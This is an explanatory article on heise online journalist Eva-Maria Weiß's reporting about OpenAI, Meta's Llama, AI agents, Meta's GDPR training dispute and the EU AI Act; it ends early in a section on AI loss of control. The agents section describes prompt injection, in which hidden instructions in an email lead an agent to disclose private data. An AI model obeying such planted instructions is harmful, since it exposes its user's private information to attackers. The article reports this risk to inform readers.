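# Eva-Maria Weiß's reporting on AI companies and AI regulation at heise online

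## Who Eva-Maria Weiß is and how to recognise her articles

Eva-Maria Weiß is a technology journalist at heise online, a German IT news site. Her subjects include the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), the European Union's rules for it, and the debate about its risks. Her own views can be hard to identify because heise online publishes news reports, commentaries and round-ups by many people, and English copies of its articles often lack the author's name. Before attributing a view to her, a reader has to check that she wrote the sentence and that the judgement in it is hers.

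### heise online and its readers

Heise Medien, part of the Heise Gruppe in Hannover, publishes heise online. The site draws on the expertise of sister publications such as the computer magazine *c't*, the IT professionals' magazine *iX* and *Technology Review*. Its editors report seven days a week on the IT industry, science and the politics around both.

In its material for advertisers, heise online calls itself the leading medium for high-tech news in the German-speaking area and reports 31,561,756 visits. It names no period, though German publishers usually count visits by the month. The figure counts visits rather than people, so one daily reader adds about thirty a month. The site also claims 388,000 decision-makers among its audience. Citing the 2026 edition of the LAE, a survey of decision-makers in German business and government, it reports 31,000 more users among business-to-business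 decision-makers, a rise of 20%. Although heise publishes these figures to sell advertising, they suggest the reader it has in mind is someone who chooses, runs or pays for computer systems, and for whom a change of management at a big AI supplier is trade news.

The publisher also has a commercial interest in AI. It sells companies a platform called heise I/O. Heise Gruppe's press release *KI-Plattform aus Deutschland für den Mittelstand / KI-Agenten für den Mittelstand* promotes the platform as the answer for firms that experiment with AI but rarely use it in a structured way. Advertisers can buy articles too, which specialist journalists write to the customer's specifications. None of this discredits the newsroom's work, but a text on a heise page may be advertising copy, which is not evidence of what any reporter thinks.

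### Bylines and closing initials

The surest way to recognise Eva-Maria Weiß's articles is by the byline, which names the author at the head of the article.

heise articles also end with a few letters in brackets, which identify a member of the editorial staff. The letters "(emw)" fit her name: Eva, Maria, Weiß. Short forms of this sort are familiar in the company. On the server that Heise Medien runs for Mastodon, a social network made up of many independent servers, the journalist Martin Holland posts as "mho".

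Initials at the end of an article are weaker evidence of authorship than a byline. They may belong to the editor who handled the text rather than the person who wrote it, since someone in the newsroom also has to handle agency stories and freelance articles. If an article has the initials but no visible byline, the evidence supports only the description "signed emw".

heise translates articles into English with what it calls technical assistance, and editors review the result before publication. Copies of the translations can lose the byline and keep only the closing letters, so readers of the English versions run into this more often than readers of the German ones. Readers can check the German original for the author and the exact wording.

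*All about global growth*, a short heise online article signed emw, shows how translation can alter a quotation. It covers the change of leadership in March 2025 at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The English version quotes the task of Mark Chen, the chief research officer, as "exploring the limits of performance and safety". But OpenAI's announcement, *Leadership updates* (2025), says Chen will make sure that the company continues to "push the frontier in capability and safety". The phrase seems to have been translated into German and back, so the quoted words are no longer OpenAI's. Pushing the frontier in safety means improving it, while exploring its limits could suggest testing how little safety is enough. A reader who took the English wording for a dig at OpenAI would be reacting to the translation rather than to what the journalist wrote.

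A similar ambiguity appears a few lines further on, where critics complain about the "security" of OpenAI's products. The German word *Sicherheit* covers both security (protection against attackers) and safety (not causing harm). In writing about AI these are different complaints, and only the German text and its context can show which one the critics meant.

Links on social media help even less with ordinary news. When heise's Mastodon account announced the 18 November edition of heise online's *KI-Update kompakt* (2026), a thrice-weekly summary of AI news, the post named no author. The edition covered Anthropic's stock market flotation and a lawsuit against OpenAI, among other things. A summary like this may condense the work of several colleagues, so a sentence in it can't safely be attributed to any one of them.

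### Reports, commentaries and whose judgement a sentence expresses

A report describes what happened and attributes judgements to the people who made them. In a commentary (*Kommentar* in German), the author argues for their own view, and a label marks the text as opinion.

heise makes the label hard to miss. Tremmel (2026), in *Kommentar zu GPT-6.1 Astra*, a piece about an OpenAI model, argues that people should stop parroting AI companies' talk of systems "out of control", because the security risks of AI lie elsewhere. The headline opens with the word *Kommentar*. The web address contains *meinung*, "opinion", where a news item has *news*, and the summary closes with "meint Sylvester Tremmel", roughly "in Sylvester Tremmel's opinion". (The topic tags are no use for this: heise tagged the commentary as news too.) The opinion is Tremmel's own and commits no colleague to it. A newsroom with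 one writer who thinks the fear of runaway AI is a smokescreen may well employ another who shares the fear.

A single paragraph in a report can contain facts, other people's criticism and the writer's own interpretation, so readers have to tell them apart sentence by sentence. The paragraph about Chen in the article signed emw contains all three.

"Mark Chen is Chief Research Officer" is a statement of fact that a reader can check. OpenAI announced the expanded role itself, and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI expands COO's role as Altman focuses on research and products* (2025) covered the same reshuffle. The English version of the article also wrongly describes Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, who had left OpenAI the previous autumn, as former chief scientists. McGrew had been chief research officer and Zoph a vice president of research. That mistake may also come from the translation, but either way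 it is a factual error and not evidence of the writer's opinions.

The criticism that OpenAI "is said to not care enough" about the security and testing of its products comes from the former employees and outsiders mentioned in the previous sentence. "Is said to" is a common English translation of the German verb form *soll*, which journalists use to show that they are passing on a claim without vouching for it. German readers recognise this as routine, but in English the phrase can look like a coy way of agreeing with the claim.

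The writer's own interpretation comes just before that. Chen is to link research more closely with product development, "apparently with the aim of bringing new products to market even faster". The writer attributes this to nobody else, and "apparently" marks it as an inference. It is a modest inference about OpenAI's motive, and the writer doesn't say whether speed is good or bad, although the criticism follows so closely that readers may judge that for themselves.

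All of these examples come from a single two-minute article, which is Weiß's work only if the letters stand for the author. They can show what the different kinds of sentence look like, but one article is too little to tell how often she writes each kind.

The article shows why quoting someone is poor evidence of agreeing with them. It reports OpenAI's assurance that Chen will work on safety as well as performance, and almost immediately afterwards reports the complaint that the company does too little about safety. A writer who agreed with everyone quoted would have to accept both. Reporters usually quote critics because a company's announcement gives only the company's side.

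The choice of subject is even weaker evidence of her views. Editors assign stories, newsrooms have to cover news that rivals break, and IT managers want to read about OpenAI whether or not the reporter finds the company interesting. If one criticism appeared in many of her reports, including some where the news did not call for it, that would be a reason to think she considers it important, but it would not show that she considers it correct. For that, a reader needs a judgement in her own voice, preferably in a commentary under her own name.

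### Terms in the AI coverage

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, but definitions differ. The article signed emw describes OpenAI's goal as an AI that is smarter than humans and benefits everyone. It also mentions a contract in which OpenAI and Microsoft instead tied AGI to a profit of 100 billion US dollars.

A company releases a model with open weights when it lets anyone download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds, whether or not it also releases the training data and code. Such a release is hard to take back. heise online's *Meta's use of EU data for AI may lead to lawsuit* reports the privacy organisation Noyb's argument that Meta could no longer retrieve its freely available Llama model or the personal data that went into it.

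The AI Act is the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, its term for models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that can do many kinds of tasks.

Legitimate interest allows a company to use personal data without consent under EU data protection law, as long as people's rights do not outweigh the company's interest. heise online's *Meta Platforms feeds its AI with data from European customers* describes the test that the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the national authorities, set for AI models. The interest must be legitimate, the processing must be necessary, and the authorities must then weigh the interest against the fundamental rights of the people concerned. Meta relies on legitimate interest to train its AI, so people who do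 not want their data used have to object. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) explains this right to users. The two heise articles on Meta are useful for the terms and the law, but without a byline naming Weiß they are not evidence of her opinion on the dispute.

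## Her reporting and commentary on AI companies

### OpenAI's change of leadership in March 2025

On 24 March 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman announced expanded roles for three of his senior staff. heise online covered the changes in *All about global growth*, a two-minute read signed emw, which drew on Altman's post and his remark to Bloomberg that he wanted to concentrate on research and products.

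Mark Chen became chief research officer, tasked with bringing research and product development closer together. He had been senior vice president of research, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces Leadership Update*. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, took over the day-to-day business. Julia Villagra became chief people officer, responsible for staffing as the company grows. Nobody succeeded Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had resigned in September 2024 along with two other senior people. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was then preparing to release its commercial arm from its non-profit board's control.

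Weiß mentions the vacant post, which Altman leaves out of the announcement, and attributes the reshuffle partly to the departures of senior people the previous autumn. Altman attributes it to growth. He says hundreds of millions of people now use OpenAI's products, and three of its leaders are taking on additional responsibilities as the company expands. Both explanations can be true, though Altman doesn't mention the departures in his.

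Apart from the mistranslated quotation and the wrong titles for two former managers, the article agrees with the announcement. But it leaves partnerships and infrastructure out of Lightcap's new responsibilities. For an AI company, infrastructure means data centres and chips, so "global growth" understates the job.

Weiß's guess that Chen's role served to bring products to market "even faster" is well supported, since Altman wrote that closer integration would allow "faster translation of research into products people love". She names none of the former employees and outsiders who complain about "security" and testing, and includes no reply from the company, so a reader can't judge how much these critics knew.

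The critics were asking for better-defended servers if by *Sicherheit* they meant security, and for longer testing and later releases if they meant safety. Safety fits much better, because the passage is about speed and testing. Another article signed emw, heise online's *OpenAI* of June 2024, supports this reading. In the English version, Jan Leike is a "security researcher" and his team a "security department", but Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which did safety research on how to keep AI systems more capable than people under control. "Security" is evidently a mistranslation there, and probably in the leadership article too.

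The new arrangement lasted about a year for Lightcap. He moved to special projects in April 2026, in a reshuffle covered by Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026), and announced in August that he was leaving. The head of safety left in the same week. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributed the recent changes mainly to strategy, as co-founder Greg Brockman was building a team to overtake Anthropic in sales to companies. The changes therefore may not support the critics of 2025.

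### Two notions of AGI

The leadership article ends with two descriptions of AGI: an AI that is smarter than humans and benefits everyone, and the mark of 100 billion US dollars in profit set in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

OpenAI could easily meet one of these descriptions of AGI without meeting the other. If it sold an assistant no smarter than a competent clerk to so many companies that its profits passed 100 billion dollars, it would have reached AGI under the contract as Weiß describes it. If it instead built a system that surpassed every living scientist and gave away all the resulting medicines, it would fully meet the first description but miss the contract's profit threshold, because it would earn nothing.

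The first description has a separate problem, which is that it combines an ability with a result. A system that surpassed everyone but enriched only its owners would not meet it, though most people would still call that system AGI. The writer makes the benefit part of what AGI is, while Altman's announcement makes it part of the company's mission to build AGI "that benefits all of humanity".

The contract was also more complicated than one line could convey. The technology site The Information had reported on it in December 2024, and other outlets passed on different parts of the report. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also generate about 100 billion dollars for early investors, a test the clerk would fail. A passage from The Information quoted by the programmer Simon Willison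 refers to systems with the ability to generate the profits, and OpenAI might have been able to claim that ability before the money arrived.

Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI, as heise online's *General artificial intelligence* explained. The 100 billion dollars were the most that early investors, including Microsoft, could claim, so the clause protected Microsoft from losing the technology before OpenAI could pay what it owed. At the time, OpenAI did not expect an annual profit before 2029. The figure therefore makes sense as a commercial safeguard, but it does not measure how intelligent a machine is.

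Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the profit threshold in October 2025. From then on, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI, according to heise online's *Microsoft and OpenAI agree on new partnership rules*. (The English version of that article gives the old threshold as revenue rather than profit, which would have been a far lower bar.) Whether OpenAI had achieved AGI also mattered less now. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Microsoft contract negotiation is a necessary step toward a future IPO* reports that Microsoft held 27% of OpenAI and kept its rights to the company's technology until 2032, including models developed after AGI. By April 2026, Willison was calling the AGI clause "now deceased".

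In the same month, Altman published new principles for OpenAI in which AGI was less prominent than in the company's 2018 charter. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), by a colleague who signs as mki, describes a shift towards treating AI as a tool that is already changing work, education and administration.

### OpenAI's move towards profit

The June 2024 article signed emw covers an earlier stage of the same story. Altman had reportedly told shareholders that OpenAI might become a for-profit benefit corporation, a company that also commits to serving the public. Until then, a non-profit had controlled the business that developed the models.

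heise online took the company's reply from the news agency Reuters. An OpenAI spokesperson had said that the non-profit was core to the mission and would continue to exist. The writer answered this directly: continuing to exist does not mean keeping the same control. It is one of the sharpest sentences in the articles signed emw, and a fair one, because the spokesperson had answered a question about power with a promise of survival.

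Weiß cited criticism from unnamed former employees, who complained that OpenAI cared only about profit, and from Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former board members. Toner had accused Altman of spreading lies about her and trying to force her off the board because he disliked a paper she had written. Both women wanted governments to regulate AI companies instead of letting them regulate themselves. Their experience inside OpenAI gives their account weight, but they were hardly neutral, since they had belonged to the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023 and had lost their seats when he returned. Weiß included no reply from Altman to the personal accusations.

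Some of the details are wrong. OpenAI, Inc. was the legal name of the non-profit, not of its for-profit subsidiary. More seriously, the article states that Leike had not commented further on his reasons for leaving, but in May 2024 he had written on X that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" at OpenAI. His post was stronger evidence than anything the anonymous former employees offered, because he was named and had led the work in question. Including it would have made the article more convincing.

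OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The non-profit continued as the OpenAI Foundation and promised 25 billion dollars for health research and for helping society cope with the disruption AI may cause. Fortune (2025) reported that critics still objected that profits meant for charity could go to investors, founders and employees. The foundation kept the right to appoint the new company's board, so it lost less control than the 2024 plan had suggested. The effect of that right will depend on whether the foundation ever uses it against the company's commercial interests.

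### Llama and the term "open source"

Meta long described its Llama models as open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has long set the standard for what that term means in software. It published a definition for AI as well on 28 October 2024, according to The Verge's *Open-source AI must reveal its training data, per new OSI definition* (2024).

*Open Source Initiative presents AI definition*, a heise online article signed emw, begins by reporting that Meta's Llama does not meet the definition. The writer gives two reasons. Meta has published the architecture and weights of the models but not the training data, so nobody else can reproduce the models. Meta also requires any provider with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission before offering Llama, whereas open-source licences let anyone use the work.

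The article slightly overstates the first requirement. It says providers must give access to the training data, but the definition asks for information about the data that is detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta meets neither requirement, but a company that trained a model on medical records it isn't allowed to publish could meet the one in the definition.

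The writer is fair to Meta in other ways, noting that it has disclosed considerably more than its competitors. The writer adds that Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, and Stability AI will also have to check their own claims to the "open source" label. Google had been more careful, calling its Gemma model "open" but never "open source". OpenAI said it could not release its models for "security" reasons, though "safety" is again the likelier meaning. The writer also notes that the OSI can denounce companies that misuse the term but cannot punish them.

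Meta could reasonably answer that very few companies have 700 million users. Everyone else can download the models, adapt them and build products on them, which is most of what a business wants from open source. But the OSI objects to Meta being the one that grants permission. It argued in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that the Llama 3 licences fail even the older definition for software, so the dispute doesn't depend on the new rules about data. If Meta can decide who may use a model, users have its permission rather than a right of their own. That should probably matter to a company that plans to build on Llama for a decade, though it may not matter to one that only wants a cheap model this year.

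When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, heise online's *Llama 4*, again signed emw, called the models "open-weight" and explained that this makes them only partially open. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, still spoke of open source in his video, but Euronews' *From a political shift to a more powerful AI* (2025) reported that the company had become more careful and called the models open weight after criticism.

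The article relies on Zuckerberg's video and Meta's own texts and cites no outside critics, so the scepticism in it is the writer's. Meta said that Behemoth, a larger model it had not yet released, beat rivals from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in some tests. The writer advised treating such results with caution, since models sometimes learn the answers in advance, and a correct answer does not prove correct reasoning. Meta also said it was well known that leading language models lean left on political questions. The writer doubted that this was as well known or as well established as Meta claimed. Both doubts are specific enough to be useful, since a reader could ask Meta whether the test questions had been in the training data, or what study of political bias it was relying on.

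Weiß was less alert to the technical figures. According to the article, the model Scout has 16 experts with 17 billion parameters each and 109 billion parameters in total, while Maverick has 128 experts of the same size and 400 billion parameters in total. Experts of that size would add up to 272 billion parameters in Scout and 2,176 billion in Maverick. Seventeen billion is the number of parameters active at one time, as the agency netzstrategen correctly says in its glossary. The models have a design called mixture of experts, which uses only some of a model's parts for any given piece of text. The English version of the article also leaves "MINT", the German equivalent of STEM, untranslated in "MINT benchmarks", which makes it sound like the name of a test.

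Weiß also omits a more practical point about the licence. Meta excludes Europeans from the rights it grants to Llama 4's multimodal models, which process images as well as text, as a commenter on the Open Source Initiative's forum pointed out. Weiß explains that Scout and Maverick are both multimodal. For a German IT manager wondering whether to install one of them, the exclusion was probably the most important fact about the release.

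*Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source* (Willison, 2025) discusses a theory that Meta kept the label because the AI Act has special rules for open-source models but does not require them to meet the OSI's definition. The October 2024 article had already pointed out this gap and raised the question of whether policy would adapt to the new definition. According to netzstrategen, Meta's frontier model of April 2026 was the first that it offered only as a closed service, so the dispute over whether to call its models open source no longer applies to its newest technology.

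### Perplexity, Google and Microsoft

In January 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released an assistant for Android phones that could write emails, order a car and reserve a table in a restaurant. It was an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user instead of only answering questions. heise online's *Perplexity Assistant*, signed emw, notes that the restaurant reservation was a familiar promise. OpenAI had made it for plug-ins, the extensions it once offered for ChatGPT. It then replaced the plug-ins with GPTs, customised versions of the chatbot, and agents came next.

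Weiß clearly explains how the new assistant differed from plug-ins. A plug-in worked only if the other company had built one, but the assistant could operate the Uber app much as a person does, without any work by Uber. She also notes that it did not work with every service and that users still had to make the final choice themselves when money was involved. Perplexity's assistant was free, while OpenAI's agent, Operator, cost 200 dollars a month.

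The most interesting passage is about the advantage Google and Microsoft get from products people already use. Google's Gemini assistant came with Android phones, including Samsung's new Galaxy S25, so millions of people would have an assistant without installing anything. Weiß compares this with Google's search engine, which had the same advantage on phones, and with Microsoft's Teams, which benefited from the many people who already used Outlook. If that is right, the best agent won't necessarily win, because many people will use whatever they already have. She cites no competition lawyer or rival company, and doesn't say whether the advantage is unfair.

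### Her commentary on AI agents

Six months later, a commentary mentioned the restaurant table again. It has a full byline, "Ein Kommentar von Eva-Maria Weiß" (a commentary by Eva-Maria Weiß), and ends with "(emw)". This confirms that the initials are hers, though not that she wrote every article that carries them. According to a short biography, she studied communication science at the University of Vienna, with a focus on media psychology, and has worked as a journalist since.

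Weiß's commentary *AI agents* argues that a program that can only book a restaurant isn't worth paying for. She was responding to OpenAI's presentation of ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. The commentary appeared within days, since the headline collection LXer listed it by 22 July.

Weiß begins by noting that companies announced first plug-ins and then GPTs as the next big thing, and that neither caught on with the general public. This gives her a reason to distrust the third announcement, but she offers no usage figures, and two failures don't show that a different technology will fail.

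Weiß also notes that companies demonstrating AI used to promise it would plan whole holidays, but now talk about booking a table. She suspects they promise less because the holiday planning worked badly. She is right that booking a table is a common example. Martina Morawietz also uses restaurant reservations to introduce Deutsche Telekom's AI phone on the company's blog.

Weiß then asks what the agent adds. In OpenAI's demonstration, it looked for a restaurant with a terrace and poached eggs on avocado bread, which Google Maps, TripAdvisor or ordinary ChatGPT could already find. The agent could also check the user's calendar for a free date and make the reservation. But this helps only people who keep a complete calendar and plan their meals by it. Most people, she says, enter only a few important dates, go spontaneously to a place around the corner that they already know, and travel once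 or twice a year. This is the best part of the commentary because Weiß judges the product by how it would fit into an ordinary week.

She anticipates the reply that agents will soon do more, especially at work, and answers it by citing Altman. He had warned against giving the agent access to emails, because an attacker could send a message with hidden instructions and get it to disclose private information. He advised giving it as little access as possible. So the tasks that would justify the price require access that the company's own chief executive considers unsafe, which leaves only the restaurant task. Her answer to whether that is worth the money is "Not for me."

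Weiß judges the agent by one errand at a time, and companies selling agents would dispute the choice of example. Morawietz describes a "virtual butler" that books tables by voice, enters appointments in the calendar and translates text. Each of these errands is worth little on its own, but the convenience may add up, particularly for someone who finds a touchscreen difficult to use.

The argument about work leaves out more, including examples already given in the January article signed emw. Salesforce was offering agents that answered customers within a predefined field of action, and Microsoft's and Zoom's assistants could summarise meetings and create appointments. A business can limit what such a program sees and does, so agents can do more than book restaurants despite the danger of giving them open access to an inbox. Programming doesn't require access to private email. By April 2026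 OpenAI was promoting its GPT-5.5 model as an agent for software development, research and data analysis, and Weiß's account of what agents could do was out of date.

Her point about access has held up better, because it applies to competent agents too. An agent that reads messages from strangers and can also open its user's private files gives an attacker a way to reach those files. Making the agent more capable does not remove this weakness, and may leave more for the attacker to steal.

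## Her reporting and commentary on AI regulation and AI risk

Weiß may well have written about the EU's AI rules and the dangers of AI, but no article or commentary by her on either subject is confirmed. Coverage of these subjects by heise online is therefore not evidence of her own views. Much of that coverage concerns personal data, as did her warning about agents and email. The biggest dispute was over Meta's plan to train its AI on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts.

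### Consent or a right to object

In May 2024 Meta began telling European users that it would use their posts for AI training unless they objected. According to heise online's *AI training with user data*, Noyb, the Vienna privacy organisation founded by Max Schrems, filed complaints in eleven European countries, arguing that Meta had to ask users for permission first.

If Meta needed consent, a user who ignored its email would stay out of the training data. heise online's *Meta cancels AI training with data under GDPR for the time being* gives Meta's figures of 260.7 million monthly Facebook users in the EU and 264.3 million on Instagram. With that many users, the default probably affects whose data is used more than any argument about privacy.

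Meta said it had sent more than two billion notifications since 22 May, or nearly four for each of those accounts. It had clearly tried to reach people, though the number doesn't show how many read the message. Noyb called the objection form a farce. Users had to log in to see it and then give personal reasons, whereas they can unsubscribe from a newsletter with one click.

Noyb overstated one part of its case when it cited the data of around four billion people, which is closer to Meta's worldwide audience than to the number of Europeans the complaints could protect. It also warned that Meta's privacy policy would allow the use of private images and of tracking data collected since 2007, whereas Meta said it planned to use posts, photos, captions and messages to its AI. Users have reason to care about both what the policy permits and what Meta plans, since a company can change its plans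 without changing its policy.

In June 2024 the Irish data protection authority, which leads the supervision of Meta in the EU, asked the company to wait. Meta said it was disappointed but paused the plan, although the English headline uses the word "cancels". The heise online writer, who signs as nie, doubted Meta's professed concern for Europe's prosperity and suggested that the company might simply be running short of training data. That is plausible, but it wouldn't make the plan unlawful, because a commercial interest can be a legitimate interest.

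The member states' authorities agreed in December 2024 that AI companies may in principle rely on legitimate interest, and Meta announced the following April that it would resume training. The Hacker News (2025) reported that training would start on 27 May 2025. Meta promised to exclude private messages between users and public posts from accounts registered to minors, but it would use people's conversations with its AI. heise online warned that objections made after 26 May might come too late for older posts and cover only new ones.

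### Whether Meta needed the posts

Under the test for legitimate interest, Meta had to show that it needed the data. It argued that only European data would let it adapt its AI to local conditions, and that Google and OpenAI had already used such data. Noyb replied that OpenAI and Mistral, a French AI company, offered models that were built without social media data and were better than Meta's in many respects.

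Both could be right. A model can learn a good deal of German from newspapers and public websites without training on Facebook posts. Meta therefore needed to show what the posts add, perhaps dialect, slang or the way people write to friends, and how much worse the model would be without them. heise online's reports contain no such measurement from Meta.

Noyb first cited a European Court of Justice ruling that Meta could not rely on legitimate interest for personalised ads. According to heise online's report, Noyb argued that the case against Meta was even stronger for AI, because people would also lose much of their ability to see, correct or delete their data.

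Meta's best answer is that the two activities have different aims. Personalised advertising builds a profile of each user, while developers train models to find patterns in the writing of millions of people and usually have no interest in any one of them. But Paulina Jo Pesch, a junior professor at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, said at an event covered by heise online's *Philosopher* that models store more than their makers want and that people can extract information from the training data. A post about someone's illness could be exposed this way even if the developer had no interest in that person.

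Pesch also doubted the promise about minors. Young people often give a false age when they open an account, and Meta does not check ages effectively, so it may treat a fourteen-year-old's posts as an adult's.

### The Cologne decision

On 12 May 2025 the consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training before it began. The centre considered the matter urgent because data is hard to remove from an AI once it has gone in, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*.

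The court refused on 23 May, four days before the training was due to start. After a preliminary review, it found no breach of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for the largest platforms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cologne Higher Regional Court issued a decision*. The Irish authority had also sided with Meta by then. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) noted that Hamburg's data protection commissioner remained critical.

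Sensitive data gave the judges the most difficulty. The GDPR gives special protection to information such as health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, and a legitimate interest alone does not justify using it. Public posts contain a lot of this information. A post thanking the nurses on a cancer ward reveals the writer's illness, and if it names the patient in the next bed, it reveals that person's illness too.

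The court nevertheless allowed the training. It reasoned that EU lawmakers had recognised in the AI Act that large generative models need "huge amounts" of text, images and other data, and that collecting these always risks picking up sensitive material unintentionally. heise online's *Cologne ruling* adds that the judges were not entirely sure and indicated that they would refer the question to the European Court of Justice if the case went to a full trial.

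Their doubt was justified, because lawmakers can acknowledge that AI companies need a great deal of data without permitting them to take it, and the AI Act expressly leaves the GDPR in force. Pesch went further and said the court apparently did not know that Meta was training a general-purpose model, not just a tool for tasks such as translation and transcription in its apps. The court's reference to large generative models suggests that it knew more than she thought. Still, her point affects the test of necessity, because it is much easier to say which data a translation tool needs than which data a general-purpose model needs.

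Noyb's *Meta AI* (2025) stressed that the court had refused only an interim injunction and that the final decision would come in the main proceedings. Noyb was not a party to the case. PwC Legal's lawyers also described the decision as a summary assessment from which a later judgment could differ, although the refusal of the injunction was final. The court had not had time to consult the European Commission or refer a question to the EU Court of Justice.

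So Meta could begin on 27 May. If it lost in court later, the posts would already have gone into the models, which the consumer centre had wanted to prevent. Damages might then be the main remedy. In a statement accompanying its cease-and-desist letter to Meta, Noyb threatened an EU-wide injunction and said that damages in a class action could reach billions. Ten euros for each monthly Facebook user in the EU would already come to 2.6 billion, but a court would first have to find both a breach and a loss.

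### People whose data was never used

Even a perfect objection form would not protect people from inferences made by models trained on other people's data. Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher and mathematician at the University of Osnabrück, spoke at the same event as Pesch about what he calls predictive power, the ability to infer unknown information about any individual. Suppose a thousand volunteers give a clinic recordings of their voices, and the clinic uses them to train a model to recognise signs of depression. An employer who obtained the model could run it on a job applicant's voice. The applicant could not have consented or objected to the training, because it used none of their data.

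Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hanna Ruschemeier propose extending to trained models the data protection rule that data collected for one purpose should not be used for another. A register would record each model's purpose, and a medical model could not be reused for recruitment. This would work well for medical models, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose model like Llama, which has no original purpose narrow enough to limit its use. For such models the EU relies mainly on the AI Act.

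### The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to document how they made the models and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning dangers on the scale of a whole society.

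The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission and published in July 2025. heise online's *AI regulation*, again signed nie, describes the code's three parts. For transparency, a provider fills in a form about its methods, data sets and the resources it used. For copyright, it promises not to collect training material from piracy sites, to respect rights holders' reservations, and to prevent infringing output as far as possible. The third part deals with systemic risks.

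The English version attributes those reservations to the "DSA Directive", but the correct law is the DSM Directive, the EU's 2019 copyright reform. The DSA is the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The error matters because the DSM Directive works much like Meta's objection form. A company may analyse works it can lawfully access, even for commercial purposes, unless the rights holder has reserved them. A photographer who has never heard of the rule is therefore treated as not having objected, just like a Facebook user who ignored the email.

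Providers don't have to sign the code, and signing does not protect them from prosecution if their measures are inadequate. Weiß still expected some to sign, because otherwise they would have to devise their own measures and persuade the authorities that these comply.

Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom, the German IT industry association, objected that providers would always have to look for new risks, often without established methods for identifying or assessing them. Bitkom represents companies that would have to pay for that search, but she has a point. A company can test whether a model gives instructions for making a nerve agent, but it is much less clear what test would show that a model harms democracy. A closed list of risks would be easier to follow, though it would also excuse providers from looking into dangers that emerged after its publication.

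### The postponement for high-risk systems

The Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants or assesses loan applications. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data and make human oversight possible. Engineers need harmonised standards, technical specifications that the EU publishes in its Official Journal, to find out what these duties mean in practice. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the standards are meant to ensure safety and accountability while leaving room for innovation and fair competition. A provider that follows them can presume that it complies with the duties they cover.

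The standards were late. EU ministers discussed the consequences in Luxembourg in June 2025, as heise online's *AI Regulation*, signed vbr, reports. The Czech Republic proposed delaying some parts of the Act by two years. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was open to longer deadlines because of the missing standards. His Danish colleague, Caroline Stage Olsen, went much further and wanted a moratorium on all new digital rules, along with a reform of the GDPR to remove obstacles to AI. (The English version calls general-purpose models "application-specific", which is the opposite of what they are.)

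Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, warned that merely discussing a delay would make companies less willing to apply the rules. She then said that the EU should not rule out a delay if the standards were not ready. Her warning was sound, because a company that expects a later deadline has little reason to prepare for the earlier one. But without standards, even a willing company would have had to guess how to comply.

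A month later, the article on the code of practice described a general postponement as even less likely and said that, at best, individual rules due later might still be discussed. That was a good forecast. The amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and postponed the duties for high-risk systems days before the first were due to apply. For uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

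Companies gained 16 months in the first case and a year in the second. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a program has to wait just as long for protection. The duties for general-purpose models were not postponed. heise online had reported that sanctions for these could begin in August 2026 at the earliest.

### Deepfakes and disinformation

The AI Act addresses deceptive images mainly through disclosure. The Bundesnetzagentur explains that most of the transparency duties aim to show people when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at something it generated. If a fake video shows a minister announcing a bank closure, a label could stop a panic if it survives copying and whoever made the video used a tool that applies one.

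Mühlhoff described a kind of propaganda that labeling would not counter. He argued that "hyperreal images", glorified pictures that are openly artificial and serve to demonstrate power, are replacing classic fake news. A politician who posts an AI picture of himself as a king is not trying to convince anyone that he was crowned, so labeling the picture as AI-generated gives viewers no new information. Mühlhoff probably goes too far if he means that such pictures have replaced deception, since a forger can still profit from a convincing fake. But he is right that disclosure only helps against people who want to deceive.

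Fake nude pictures of real people cause another harm that a label can't repair, because the victim suffers even if every viewer knows the picture is false. In July 2025 heise online listed such pictures among the risks that providers might have to examine under the code of practice. The EU has since banned AI "nudification" apps through the Digital Omnibus, which added the ban to the Act. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that the ban began to apply in December 2026.

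### Present harms and loss of control

Some people worry about AI harms that already exist, such as surveillance, unfair decisions and badly paid work. Others fear that people will lose control of future systems more capable than humans, and their gravest warning is of human extinction.

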